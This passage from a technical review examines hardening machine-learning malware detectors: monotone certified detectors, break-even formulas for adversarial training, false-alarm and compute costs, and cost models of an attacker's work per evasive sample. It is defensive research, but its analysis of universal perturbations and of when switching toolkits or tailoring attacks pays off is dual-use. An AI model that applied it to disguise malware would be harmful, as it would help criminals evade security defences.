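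Realistic samples were much more useful for training when they were chosen to evade the detector. When Lucas and colleagues applied Disp's changes at random, training on the resulting files reduced Disp's success rate only from 90% to 78%. When they used the network's gradients to choose evasive changes, training under the same conditions reduced it to 13%. Both sets of files came from the same kind of transformation and should still have worked as programs. A defender therefore needs samples that exploit the detector's weaknesses, as well as knowledge of what an attacker's tools can do.

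Protection carried over well to stronger versions of the same attack. Networks trained on Disp samples with at most ten rounds of modification resisted attacks with up to 200. Training with a 1% increase in file size also protected against increases of 3% and 5%. Against these detectors, then, an attacker may gain more by changing tools than by using the same tool for longer. This may not hold for every detector, since the Android network of Labaca-Castro and colleagues missed more malware as attacks chained together more modifications from the toolkit used in training.

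### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on several. Lucas and colleagues' combined network did well against all three attacks. It was slightly worse against Disp and IPR than the networks specialised for those attacks, but it was better against the Kreuk attack than the network specialised for it, probably because the Disp samples also helped.

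Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the same question for image classifiers. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation reduces robustness to another when the model can rely less on the features exposed to the first only by relying more on those exposed to the second. In their experiments, no network trained on several types was as robust to each type as a network trained on that type alone. The proof does not apply directly to malware, and the result for the Kreuk attack shows that training on several malware attacks can sometimes help against one of them.

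Lucas and colleagues also tested the combined network against transformations from *MAB-Malware*, which it had not trained on. Its robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the undefended network, but it still missed about half of the modified malware. Some of the transformations occasionally broke the files, so not all the successful evasions would have been useful to an attacker.

Training on a broad mixture of attacks requires enough samples. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026) provides nearly 78,000 modified Windows files from five generators, one of them run in two configurations. One part of the dataset is labeled by malware family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware.

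To test how the samples affect training, the researchers built new decision-tree classifiers on EMBER's features. Before they added any modified files to the training data, 26.1% of modified files evaded the classifier for the family-labelled part, and 72.9% evaded the one for the type-labelled part. Adding modified files correctly labelled as malware reduced evasion in both cases, apart from minor fluctuations.

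Incorrect labels made the detector easier to evade. When modified malware labelled as harmless made up just 0.5% of the training data for the family-labelled part, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Overall performance on unmodified files hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Such mislabelling could happen if a defender labels newly collected files with an existing detector that the modifications already fool. On the family-labelled part, training still helped when 10% of the added samples were mislabelled, but it did harm when 20% were. The type-labelled part tolerated somewhat more errors.

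The test files came from the same generators as the training samples, so these results do not show that the protection extends to new tools. Training on four generators and testing on the fifth could show whether it does. The files are also unevenly spread across the generators, with Pesidious producing 47.5% of the family-labelled ones. Some of the modified files may no longer work, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise files that are useless to an attacker.

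### Detectors whose score cannot fall

All of these methods train on example attacks, with no guarantee that the protection extends to others. A monotone detector instead rules out a whole class of attacks. Its score never falls when a feature increases, so an attacker who can only increase features cannot make detected malware look harmless, however many they change.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, make this precise. Let $z$ be a program, $\varphi(z)$ its feature vector, $f$ the detector's score and $t$ the threshold. The detector is robust to a toolkit if, for every program $z'$ that an attacker can produce from $z$ with that toolkit,

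$$f(\varphi(z)) \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(z')) \ge t$$

Two conditions guarantee this. First, no transformation in the toolkit may lower any feature, so every feature in $\varphi(z')$ is at least as large as it was in $\varphi(z)$. Second, the detector must be monotone, meaning that larger features never give a lower score. Then $f(\varphi(z')) \ge f(\varphi(z)) \ge t$, so the modified program still scores at or above the threshold.

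The guarantee covers both input-specific attacks and universal perturbations, so the universal evasion rate would be exactly zero for any chain from such a toolkit. Most earlier certified detectors guarantee much less. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter the result. Gimenez and colleagues point out that such guarantees are of limited use against malware, because attackers can make large changes.

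A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. If the toy detector's negative weights (-1.5, -1.0 and -0.8) all become zero, the three malware samples keep their scores of 1, 2 and 4 whatever the attacker adds.

But the harmless app from the same example now scores 1.5 instead of -1.0, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.5 would clear the app but miss the first malware sample. A monotone detector is safe from added signs of harmlessness because it doesn't use them, but this leaves it with less evidence for telling harmless programs from malware.

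#### The price in accuracy

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows files that are hard to decrease without the source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions. This choice suits an attacker like the malware service, which probably has only compiled files. The researchers then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

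The table gives the AUC-ROC and the share of files that resisted all eight attacks.

| Model | 40 features: AUC-ROC | 40 features: resisted | EMBER: AUC-ROC | EMBER: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 0.899 | 100% | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |
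| Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.962 | 81.0% |

With the 40 features, making the boosted trees monotone reduced their AUC-ROC from 0.923 to 0.762, and the neural network's fell even more. Gimenez and colleagues do not report true positive rates at a low false positive rate, where the practical damage could be worse than it appears from the AUC-ROC.

Most of the measured robustness came from the choice of features. With the 40 features, the ordinary neural network also resisted every attack, and the random forest resisted 98.5% with a much higher AUC-ROC than any monotone model had on those features. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. The guarantee therefore added almost nothing to the robustness measured in these tests. It is valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody ran, including attacks with no time limit, as long as they only increase features.

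That guarantee does not hold for EMBER's features, and the monotone models were no more robust than the ordinary ones. EMBER's features include the proportion of each byte value in a file, which an attacker can lower just by adding other bytes. If 30 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values reduces its proportion from 30% to 15%.

DREBIN's features are better suited to a monotone detector. They record whether a string is present, so a toolkit that only adds code can only change them from 0 to 1. In principle, a monotone detector with these features would completely stop the Android attack by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, though it might perform much worse on unmodified apps.

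#### Learning which features are safe

Choosing features by hand requires expert knowledge of what attackers can do, which Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn from 1,033 modified files. The simplest method discards every EMBER feature that decreased in any of these files. A monotone model of the remaining features is robust to all the changes in those examples. After this selection, even ordinary models resisted every attack in the tests, with an AUC-ROC of 0.938 for boosted trees and 0.952 for a random forest.

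The second method, ERDALT, combines features before passing them to a monotone neural network. Suppose an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1. The attacker could also make the reverse replacement and so could lower either count, which means neither is a safe feature on its own. The detector can use their sum, which doesn't change. ERDALT learns weighted sums like this one that no observed modification lowers.

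If the attacker chains several transformations, their effects on each weighted sum add up, and since none is negative, the total can't be either. This makes the detector robust to chains of any length, but only if the transformations have a finite set of possible effects and the defender knows them all. To learn these effects from examples, Gimenez and colleagues assume that a transformation changes the feature vector in the same way for every program. But Pierazzi and colleagues showed that real transformations often have side effects that vary from program to program, so ERDALT's guarantee may not hold even for a familiar toolkit.

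In the tests, ERDALT had an AUC-ROC of 0.930 and resisted 96% of the attacks. Ordinary adversarial training was about as robust and had an AUC-ROC of up to 0.976. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack but reduced the AUC-ROC to 0.855. The training examples and the test attacks all came from the same software package, so the comparison does not show which method would best resist attacks from a new one.

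#### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee for monotone detectors depends on an accurate description of what attackers can do. An attacker with the source code can remove imported functions, which lowers one of the 40 features. Compressing a file, one of the Windows transformations that Labaca-Castro and colleagues used, could also hide some of its contents from the detector and lower features that depend on them. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must update the analysis as attackers gain new abilities.

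The guarantee also does not help with malware that the detector misses in its original form. A monotone detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.762 would miss a lot of malware, or raise many false alarms, even if attackers modified nothing. A malware service could look for programs that already evade the detector and use them unmodified.

The approach would have helped against the Cylance bypass, though. If the detector had been monotone and recorded only whether certain strings were present, the strings Skylight Cyber added could not have lowered a file's score. The defender would not have needed to know which strings the attacker would choose.

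## What hardening costs the defender

Hardening a detector makes it miss more unperturbed malware, raise more false alarms and use more computing time. The extra missed malware is the easiest of these to weigh against the benefit, because both can be counted in malware samples. Hardening reduces total misses only if enough of the malware carries a universal perturbation.

### The break-even share

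Let $q$ be the share of malware that carries the perturbation. A detector misses an unmodified sample with probability $1-\mathrm{TPR}$. It catches a modified sample only if it would have caught the original and the perturbation fails to hide it, so it misses a modified sample with probability $1-\mathrm{TPR}\times(1-\mathrm{UER})$. The overall share of malware missed is

$$m(q) = (1-q)(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + q\,[1-\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{UER})] = 1-\mathrm{TPR} + q\cdot\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{UER}$$

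Hardening lowers the TPR, which raises $m$ when $q$ is zero, and lowers the UER, which makes $m$ grow more slowly as $q$ rises. With subscript 0 for the undefended detector and 1 for the hardened one, the two miss equally many samples when

$$q^* = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1}{\mathrm{TPR}_0\,\mathrm{UER}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1\,\mathrm{UER}_1}$$

For the Android network that Labaca-Castro and colleagues hardened for three epochs, attacked with ten transformations, this gives

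$$q^* = \frac{0.900-0.871}{0.900\times 0.995-0.871\times 0.197} = \frac{0.029}{0.724} \approx 4.0\%$$

If 10 out of 1,000 malicious apps carry the perturbation, the undefended network misses about 109 of the 1,000 and the hardened one about 131. If 100 carry it, the undefended network misses about 190 and the hardened one about 146. Five epochs of hardening give almost the same break-even share, 3.9%.

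For the Windows detector at a threshold of 0.90, attacked with four transformations, the share is much higher:

$$q^* = \frac{0.921-0.836}{0.921\times 0.341-0.836\times 0.001} = \frac{0.085}{0.313} \approx 27\%$$

The share is higher because hardening cost more TPR and had less evasion to prevent.

The table applies the same formula to other detectors from these experiments. The Android rows use ten transformations, and the second Windows row uses the most effective chain against each detector.

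| Detector and training | TPR before and after | UER before and after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android network, transformed apps | 90.0%, 87.1% | 99.5%, 19.7% | 4.0% |
| Android network, feature space, 40 changes, mixed | 90.0%, 87.7% | 99.5%, 66.6% | 7.4% |
| Android network, feature space, 40 changes, pure | 90.0%, 34.7% | 99.5%, 3.6% | 63% |
| Android linear detector, transformed apps, five epochs | 85.5%, 76.1% | 100%, 82.6% | 42% |
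| Windows trees, threshold 0.90 | 92.1%, 83.6% | 34.1%, 0.1% | 27% |
| Windows trees, threshold 0.87 | 93.0%, 85.3% | 20.3%, 2.6% | 46% |

The Android network with the lowest UER has the highest break-even share in the table. A defender who chose a detector by UER alone would pick one that increases total misses unless most malware carries the perturbation.

These shares depend on several assumptions:

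- The TPR and the UER have to refer to the same threshold. This holds for the Windows rows, but for Android the threshold behind the UER is uncertain.
- The UER has to cover only malware that the detector caught before modification, which is why the formula multiplies it by the TPR.
- Malware that the detector misses in its original form has to stay hidden after modification. This may be wrong for the hardened Windows trees, which may treat traces of the transformations as evidence of malware. If they caught every modified file, the 27% would fall to about 18%.
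- The malware in the two tests has to be comparable. On Windows, the TPR and the UER come from different collections of files.

A stronger attack would also raise the break-even share, though on Android it would have to be much stronger to matter. If a better search raised the hardened network's UER from 19.7% to 50%, the share would rise only to 6.3%. At a UER of 90%, it would be 26%.

The defender also needs an estimate of $q$, which is hard to get because the perturbed files that matter most are the ones the detector let through. One way is to take malware that other methods identified later and check how much of it shares the same modification. $q$ could change quickly if a large malware service adopted a new perturbation. One busy service might be enough to reach the Android network's 4%, but the perturbation would have to be very common to reach the Windows shares of 27% and 46%.

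### False alarms after retraining

The formula counts only missed malware. For Android this is a fair comparison, because Labaca-Castro and colleagues measured both TPRs at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, so the two detectors raise the same number of false alarms on the same harmless apps. Matching the FPRs requires setting a separate threshold for each detector, so a defender who installs a retrained detector but keeps the old threshold may get a very different FPR.

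Adversarial training tends to raise the scores of harmless programs, as it did for the harmless app in the toy example. Suppose that 1% of harmless programs score above a threshold of 0.50 before retraining and 3% do afterwards. If the defender keeps that threshold, a million harmless files would produce 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Raising the threshold to, say, 0.70 might bring the FPR back to 1%, but the detector would then miss some malware it would have caught at 0.50. A table of TPRs at an FPR of 1% would reflect the missed malware but not the extra false alarms at the old threshold.

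The Windows experiment compared the detectors at fixed score thresholds, so its break-even shares leave out any change in false alarms. If retraining lowered the scores of harmless files along with those of malware, the defender could lower the threshold and recover some of the lost TPR. Raising TPR to 88%, for example, would reduce the break-even share from 27% to about 13%. If retraining raised the scores of harmless files, the defender would have to raise the threshold and miss more malware, which would increase the break-even share.

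Bostani and colleagues measured clean performance without resetting a threshold. Their classifiers pick whichever class gets the higher score, and the F1 score combines the results:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of malicious apps caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of malicious apps missed. The F1 score of the linear detector on DREBIN's features fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after training on PGD, the gradient attack on feature vectors, with up to 100 changes. About one app in ten in the dataset is malicious. If the detector caught 80 of 100 malicious apps both before and after training, false alarms would have risen from about 6 to about 40 among 900 harmless apps. The F1 score alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from false alarms and how much from missed malware.

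Training on the realistic attack PK-Greedy lowered the same linear detector's F1 score by only one point, to 85.1%. The neural network on DREBIN's features lost almost nothing with any of the attacks. Its F1 score was 88.9% before hardening and between 88.8% and 90.4% afterwards, and Bostani and colleagues found that the score can vary between runs of the same training. These results can't be compared directly with the 2.9 points of TPR that Labaca-Castro and colleagues' network lost, because an F1 score at one default threshold can stay the same while detection at a low FPR gets worse.

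### How much of the malware to modify

The share of malware that the defender modifies during training affects both sides of the break-even calculation. Bostani and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 100% in steps of ten, using PGD and JSMA to change up to 50 features per sample.

As the share of adversarial examples in training grew, the linear detector gained the most robustness but also lost the most clean performance. On DREBIN's features, training on PGD examples closed more than 60% of its gap to perfect robust accuracy, but its clean performance dropped markedly. The neural network often became more robust with little or no loss of clean performance. The decision tree lost a little clean performance on DREBIN's sparse features and more on RAMDA's dense ones.

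Bostani and colleagues therefore advise defenders to start by modifying a small share of the training malware and to increase it while measuring both robustness and clean performance. They warn against modifying all the malware when training a linear model. Doing so can also harm a neural network. In feature-space training with 40 changes, going from modifying half the malware to modifying all of it raised the break-even share from 7.4% to 63%.

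The best share therefore depends on $q$. If little malware carries a perturbation, a small loss of TPR can outweigh a large reduction in the UER, so the defender should modify less. A defender under heavy attack can modify more.

### Computing time

Most of the extra computation goes into generating modified samples, and the time this takes depends heavily on the attack. Bostani and colleagues report 0.002 to 0.09 seconds per sample for PGD and JSMA, which change only the feature vector, and more than 200 seconds for PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, which modify real apps.

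To make training on realistic attacks practical, the researchers worked out in advance how each transformation changes the feature vector, then applied those changes directly to the vectors. This cut the time to about one second per sample. Training a neural network on PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours per epoch on a server with an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Across all settings, a model took 4 to 140 hours to train, and the whole study of more than 1,000 models took over six months.

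Attacks that tailor the modification to each sample need a separate search for each one. A universal attack can use one search for all the malware in a minibatch. On images, this made adversarial training only about twice as slow as ordinary training. The speedup may be smaller on malware, because the search must still compute how each candidate transformation affects every sample in the minibatch.

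Detectors that read raw bytes are harder to train this way because there is no small feature vector to use as a shortcut. Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimated in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) that the best adversarial training from 2023, which used the three attacks Disp, IPR and Kreuk, needed about 15 million seconds of processor time, or 173 days. Their replacement, GreedyBlock, doesn't run those attacks.

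GreedyBlock picks one file in each training batch and finds the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's decision. It replaces one to five of these blocks with values that push the detector towards the wrong answer, then trains the detector on the altered file with the correct label. The method skips the slow analysis needed to keep the file working, so the altered file no longer runs as a program.

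An earlier version of this idea, from 2023, scattered the changed bytes through half the files in each batch and badly damaged clean performance. Lucas and colleagues made four changes:

- They grouped the changed bytes into blocks, which is closer to what Disp and Kreuk do.
- They altered one file per batch, so that the detector still trains mostly on ordinary files.
- They added dropout, which randomly blanks part of the network's input or internal activity, so that the detector relies less on a few bytes.
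- They also tried changing fewer bytes and training for up to three epochs instead of one.

The table compares the most robust MalConv network from each method. Attack success is the highest rate across seven attack settings on 100 malicious files, and the TPR is measured at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training | Highest attack success | TPR, unmodified malware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 96% | not given |
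| Disp, IPR and Kreuk (2023) | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Scattered bytes (2023) | 79% | 76% | 2.3 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 10.8 days |

GreedyBlock resisted the attacks better than training on those attacks did, with no measurable loss of true positive rate (TPR). This is a strong counterexample to the idea that robustness must reduce performance on clean files, though it comes from one dataset. The attacks tailored each modification to a single file, and Lucas and colleagues did not test modifications reused across files.

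Training can take much longer than the "hours" in the paper's title suggests. The best network took about 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, though some less robust ones took around 28 hours or less. The best GreedyBlock detector that used another network design, AvastNet, took 37 days.

The 173-day figure is the total time to generate every sample, but the 2023 project had 13 servers. Split evenly among them, the work would take about 13 days. GreedyBlock can run on a single server without a graphics processor, so a defender with a cluster may save more in hardware than in calendar time.

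Finding the best GreedyBlock network took much longer than training it. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings and attacked them all, which took several months. Producing one modified file took 908 seconds on average with IPR, 487 with Disp and about 5 with Kreuk. At those averages, running all seven attack settings once on 100 files takes about 2.8 days of processor time per detector, or more than 1,000 days for all 375.

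To reduce this, they trained a simple regression model to predict a detector's robustness from measures that are quick to compute, such as its true positive rate, its resistance to the Kreuk attack and the size of its gradients. They used the predictions to stop training unpromising detectors early and to choose which ones to attack. This cut training from 375 epochs to 219 and the number of detectors attacked from 375 to 50, and it usually still found the most robust detector. Attacking 50 detectors would still take about 140 days of processor time. A defender might avoid most of that in later updates by reusing the settings that worked, if they still suit the new data.

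Adversarial training adds no computation when the detector scans files, because it changes the detector's parameters but not its size. Smoothing defences add computation to every scan because they classify many altered copies of each file. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) puts the computation for smoothing defences at 4 to 22 times that of an undefended detector.

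### Retraining as malware changes

A defender must repeat the hardening whenever the detector needs an update. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, from April 2026, measured the drawbacks of doing this every month. Its detector, AdvDA, converts each Windows file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. At each update, it trains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent labelled ones, and learns internal features that are similar for both groups.

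The older malware dated from March to May 2024. The researchers updated the detector with programs from each month between July and November and tested it on malware from the following month. Each month in that period, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The researchers then hardened the updated detector by continuing its training on modified files.

The study used two attacks, both tailored to individual files. PGD changes the image directly, using full knowledge of the detector. MalGuise modifies the program itself, using only the detector's score. The table gives averages over the five updates, run on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. TPR and attack success are also averaged over FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

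| Training | Hours per update | TPR, unmodified malware | Success of the attack it trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.24 | 70.3% | PGD 100%, MalGuise 12.9% |
| PGD, small changes | 0.90 | 66.6% | 3.2% |
| PGD, larger changes | 0.90 | 57.5% | 12.1% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 0.76 | 70.0% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, old and recent malware | 18.40 | 31.3% | 3.2% |

The PGD rows show the version that modified both old and recent programs to maximise the detector's error.

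The defence with the lowest MalGuise success rate took by far the longest to update, at 18.40 hours per update. Modifying the old malware took 17.66 of those hours. The old malware stays the same from month to month, but the modified versions have to evade the current detector, so the researchers generated them again at every update.

This defence lowered the TPR by 32–44 percentage points, depending on the FPR. On average, the TPR fell from 70.3% to 31.3%, so the detector missed more than half of the malware it used to catch. Training on larger PGD changes lowered the TPR by 10–16 points. The paper reports both ranges as percentages, though they are percentage points.

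According to the break-even formula, with MalGuise's success rate in place of the UER, training on modified versions of both old and recent malware would never reduce the number of malicious files missed. Even if every malicious file carried a MalGuise modification, the undefended detector would miss about 39% of them and the hardened one about 70%. Using only recent malware for this training would reduce misses if more than about 5% of malicious files carried the modification, and the resulting TPR loss of 0.3 points is small compared with the variation between months.

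The success rates come only from malware that all nine detectors in the study had caught, as few as 54 files in one test. These were the easiest files to detect, so the attack would probably succeed more often on malware in general. But its success rate against the undefended detector, measured at 12.9%, would have to exceed about 57% before the defence that most weakens detection of unmodified malware could reduce total misses.

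The researchers attribute the loss to the old malware, whose modified versions resembled neither ordinary programs nor recent ones. The result also fits the earlier evidence on how much malware to modify. When the defender modified only recent malware, the detector still trained on ordinary old samples, much as it does in the mixed setting.

With fewer than 500 recent labeled programs per update, keeping the false positive rate low required a detection threshold close to 1, which made the detector unusable. The researchers set each detector's threshold using harmless files with no collection dates, and assumed that harmless software stayed the same over time. The study therefore can't show whether new harmless programs would raise more false alarms after hardening.

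If a detector is updated monthly, computing time rules out only the slowest methods. An 18-hour update fits easily, and so does GreedyBlock's 11 days, but 173 days of computing would have to be split across many machines, or the detector would be out of date before it was ready.

New attack tools can also force an update between scheduled ones. Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, suggest applying their training incrementally, as a patch, when someone discovers new transformations. For each patch, the defender would have to generate samples, train the detector and set its threshold again. A linear detector might also lose robustness to earlier perturbations, so its defender would have to keep the old transformations in the training data, and each patch would take longer than the last.

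## How hardening changes the cost of each evasive sample

Labaca-Castro and colleagues argue that hardening forces attackers either to find new transformations or to tailor an attack to each file, which may take longer chains of transformations and break more programs. Their experiments measured how many samples still evade a hardened detector, but not how much work each one takes. Both matter to an attacker. A detector that misses one disguised file in five is a small obstacle to someone with plenty of files that are easy to modify, while a detector that an attacker can always evade eventually may still take too much work to be worth attacking.

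### Measures of an attacker's work

Researchers have used several measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Files submitted to the detector during the search | Work done away from the detector, and the risk of drawing attention |
| Features changed | Positions in the feature vector that differ after the attack | Some features are much harder to change than others |
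| Chain length | Transformations applied to one file | One transformation may change a single feature or hundreds |
| Added file size | Extra bytes or code in the modified file | Padding a file takes almost no effort |
| Computing time | Time spent finding and applying a modification | The human work of building a toolkit |
| Broken files | Modified programs that no longer work | The effort behind the ones that do |

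For black-box attacks, researchers usually count queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this treats all queries as equal. A query that the classifier flags as malicious can lead to throttling or a suspended account, so it costs the attacker more than one that passes. They designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of these need many more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even the few hundred flagged queries that remain are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) has the opposite concern: stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and those add up too. A fairer total gives each kind its own weight:

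$$Q = c_f N_f + c_u N_u$$

$N_f$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged queries, and $c_f$ and $c_u$ are their costs per query. If a flagged query costs 1,000 units and an unflagged one costs 0.1, then 100 flagged queries cost 100,000 units and two million unflagged ones cost 200,000.

When a search starts from detected malware, the detector flags every query until the first success. This matters little to an attacker with a private copy of the detector, but a lot to one who must query a vendor's online service. A universal perturbation limits this exposure to the search, because the attacker can apply the finished chain to other files without any queries.

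Counting files that no longer work as malware can make an attack look far easier than it is. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked 13 neural networks by changing feature vectors directly. The networks detected an average of only 0.62% of the modified vectors. When the researchers turned 495 of the vectors into real PDF files, the networks detected 35% of them, and many of the rest were no longer malicious. The attack produced a file that was still malicious and evaded detection only 6% of the time, or about once in 17 attempts.

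### The search cost on Windows

In the Windows attack by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, the search tried every transformation in the toolkit at every step of the chain, on every file in the exploration set. The number of trials is

$$r = |E| \cdot |\mathbf{T}| \cdot |\mathcal{T}| = 100 \times 10 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

where $|E|$ is the number of exploration files, $|\mathbf{T}|$ is the length of the chain and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of transformations in the toolkit. The best chain had only four transformations, so 4,000 of these trials would have been enough to find it.

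The search used 10,000 trials, or about ten for each of the 992 test files. Over a million files, the same search would come to 0.01 trials per file. The chain hid only 298 of the test files, so the experiment used about 34 trials for each evasive file. After hardening, at the threshold of 0.90, about one file in the test set would have evaded detection, so the same search would have used about 10,000 trials for each evasive file.

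The same search on a single file would take up to 10 × 10 = 100 trials, so finding the universal chain takes as many trials as tailoring a chain to each of 100 files. After that, disguising another file only requires applying the chain's four transformations, so reuse saves work for an attacker with more than about 100 files to disguise.

Trials are a poor unit for comparing platforms, however. On Android, the exploration set probably contained about 900 malicious apps that the detector caught, based on the set's size and the share of malware in the dataset. With 1,395 transformations and ten steps, the formula gives more than 12 million trials. Labaca-Castro and colleagues still say that search takes little computation, so an Android trial must be much faster than a Windows one. The formula also leaves out the work of assembling the toolkit and of checking in a sandbox, an isolated environment,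 that the modified Windows programs still worked.

### A model of cost per evasive sample

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, criticise most research on adversarial examples for ignoring what it costs to create them. They divide an attacker's costs into initial costs, which are the same however many samples the attacker modifies, and ongoing costs for each sample. Applied to a universal perturbation, this division gives a simple model:

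$$C = \frac{S/n + a}{\mathrm{UER}}$$

$C$ is the cost per evasive sample, $S$ is the cost of the search, $n$ is the number of samples to which the attacker applies the chain, and $a$ is the cost of applying it to one sample. The detector would catch all $n$ samples if they were unmodified. Dividing by the universal evasion rate (UER) accounts for the modified samples that the detector still catches.

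In the following example the costs are hypothetical, in units of the cost of modifying one sample. Only the UERs are real: they are those of the Android network under ten transformations, 99.5% before hardening and 19.7% after. With $S$ = 1,000, $a$ = 1 and $n$ = 10,000, hardening raises the cost per evasive sample from 1.11 to 5.58:

$$\frac{1{,}000/10{,}000 + 1}{0.995} \approx 1.11 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000/10{,}000 + 1}{0.197} \approx 5.58$$

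The increase is about fivefold for any values of $S$, $n$ and $a$, as long as hardening changes nothing except the UER.

Suppose the attacker can get a new toolkit for 20,000 units, and another search, again costing 1,000, brings the UER back to 99.5%. The table compares the cost per evasive sample for operators of different sizes.

| Samples | Before hardening | After, old toolkit | After, new toolkit |
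|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.06 | 55.84 | 212.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.01 | 10.15 | 22.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 5.58 | 3.12 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 5.13 | 1.22 |

An operator with 1,000 samples does better to keep the old toolkit and accept a fivefold increase. One with 100,000 samples can buy the new toolkit and pay only 20% more than before hardening. The two options cost the same when

$$n = \frac{21{,}000 \times 0.197 - 1{,}000 \times 0.995}{0.995 - 0.197} \approx 3{,}940$$

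In this example, hardening deters small operators much more than it deters large services. The result depends heavily on the price of the toolkit. At 200,000 units, the toolkit would be worth buying only for attackers who produce more than about 48,000 samples. At less than about 4,050 units, it would be worth buying for everyone.

Comparing costs per sample also ignores revenue. The new toolkit lets the attacker hide about five times as many of the same files. If a malware service earns $v$ units from each evasive sample, it recovers the toolkit's cost once the extra revenue, $0.798 \times n \times v$, exceeds 20,000 units. That takes about 2,500 samples at a price of 10 units each, or about 1,250 at 20 units. Higher prices let smaller services afford new tools, so applying the model to a real service would require prices from criminal markets.

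Samsinger and colleagues also allow for a penalty when an attack fails, since a failure may teach the defender something about the attacker's methods. With a penalty of $f$ for each failed sample, the model becomes

$$C = \frac{S/n + a + f(1-\mathrm{UER})}{\mathrm{UER}}$$

If $f$ = 1 and the attacker keeps the old toolkit for 10,000 samples, the cost per evasive sample rises almost ninefold, from 1.11 to 9.66. Such a penalty could be especially large for a universal perturbation, because one captured sample may reveal the chain that hides all the others.

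### Chain length and failed files

The fivefold increase assumes that applying ten transformations takes the same effort as applying one. If effort is instead proportional to the number of transformations, the increase is about fortyfold. Against the undefended Android network, a single insertion had a UER of 78.8%, so an attacker needed about 1.3 insertions for each evasive app. Against the hardened network, chains of ten needed the fewest insertions of any reported length, about 51 for each evasive app, at a UER of 19.7%.

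The true figure is probably between five and forty. An automated tool may take little more time to insert ten pieces of code than to insert one, especially if it spends most of that time unpacking and rebuilding the app. But longer chains of insertions make the app more conspicuous.

A chain that fails on a file will fail again if the attacker reapplies it to the same file, so a UER of 19.7% does not mean that a particular file will get through after about five attempts. This matters little to someone spreading many interchangeable samples, who can discard the failures. It is a serious problem for a service paid to disguise one particular program, because the chain will fail on about four such programs in five.

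The service could try a second chain, but this helps only with files that the first chain did not hide. Two chains with UERs of 19.7% would together hide 35.5% of files if their successes were independent, but only 19.7% if both worked on the same files. Labaca-Castro and colleagues do not report how often different chains hide the same files from a hardened detector.

### Switching to tailored attacks

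An attacker can also tailor a modification to each file instead of using a universal perturbation. The attacker then can't spread the cost of one search over many files, and the cost per evasive sample is $b/E$, where $b$ is the cost of attacking one file and $E$ is the share of files on which the attack succeeds.

In the example with 10,000 samples, reusing a chain against the hardened detector costs 5.58 units per evasive sample. A tailored attack that succeeds 40% of the time, the higher of the two rates that Labaca-Castro and colleagues cite for Windows, would be cheaper if it cost less than 2.23 units per file. At the more typical rate they cite, 24%, it would have to cost less than 1.34 units. An operator with 100 samples has more reason to switch, because reusing a chain costs 55.84 units per evasive sample, and a tailored attack that succeeds 40% of the time would be worth up to 22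 units per file.

These success rates were measured on undefended detectors, and hardening may reduce them. Labaca-Castro and colleagues left for future work the question of whether their training also protects against tailored attacks. They doubt that the increase from 24% to 40% justifies the extra computation, which includes training a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which transformations to choose) and running a new attack on every file.

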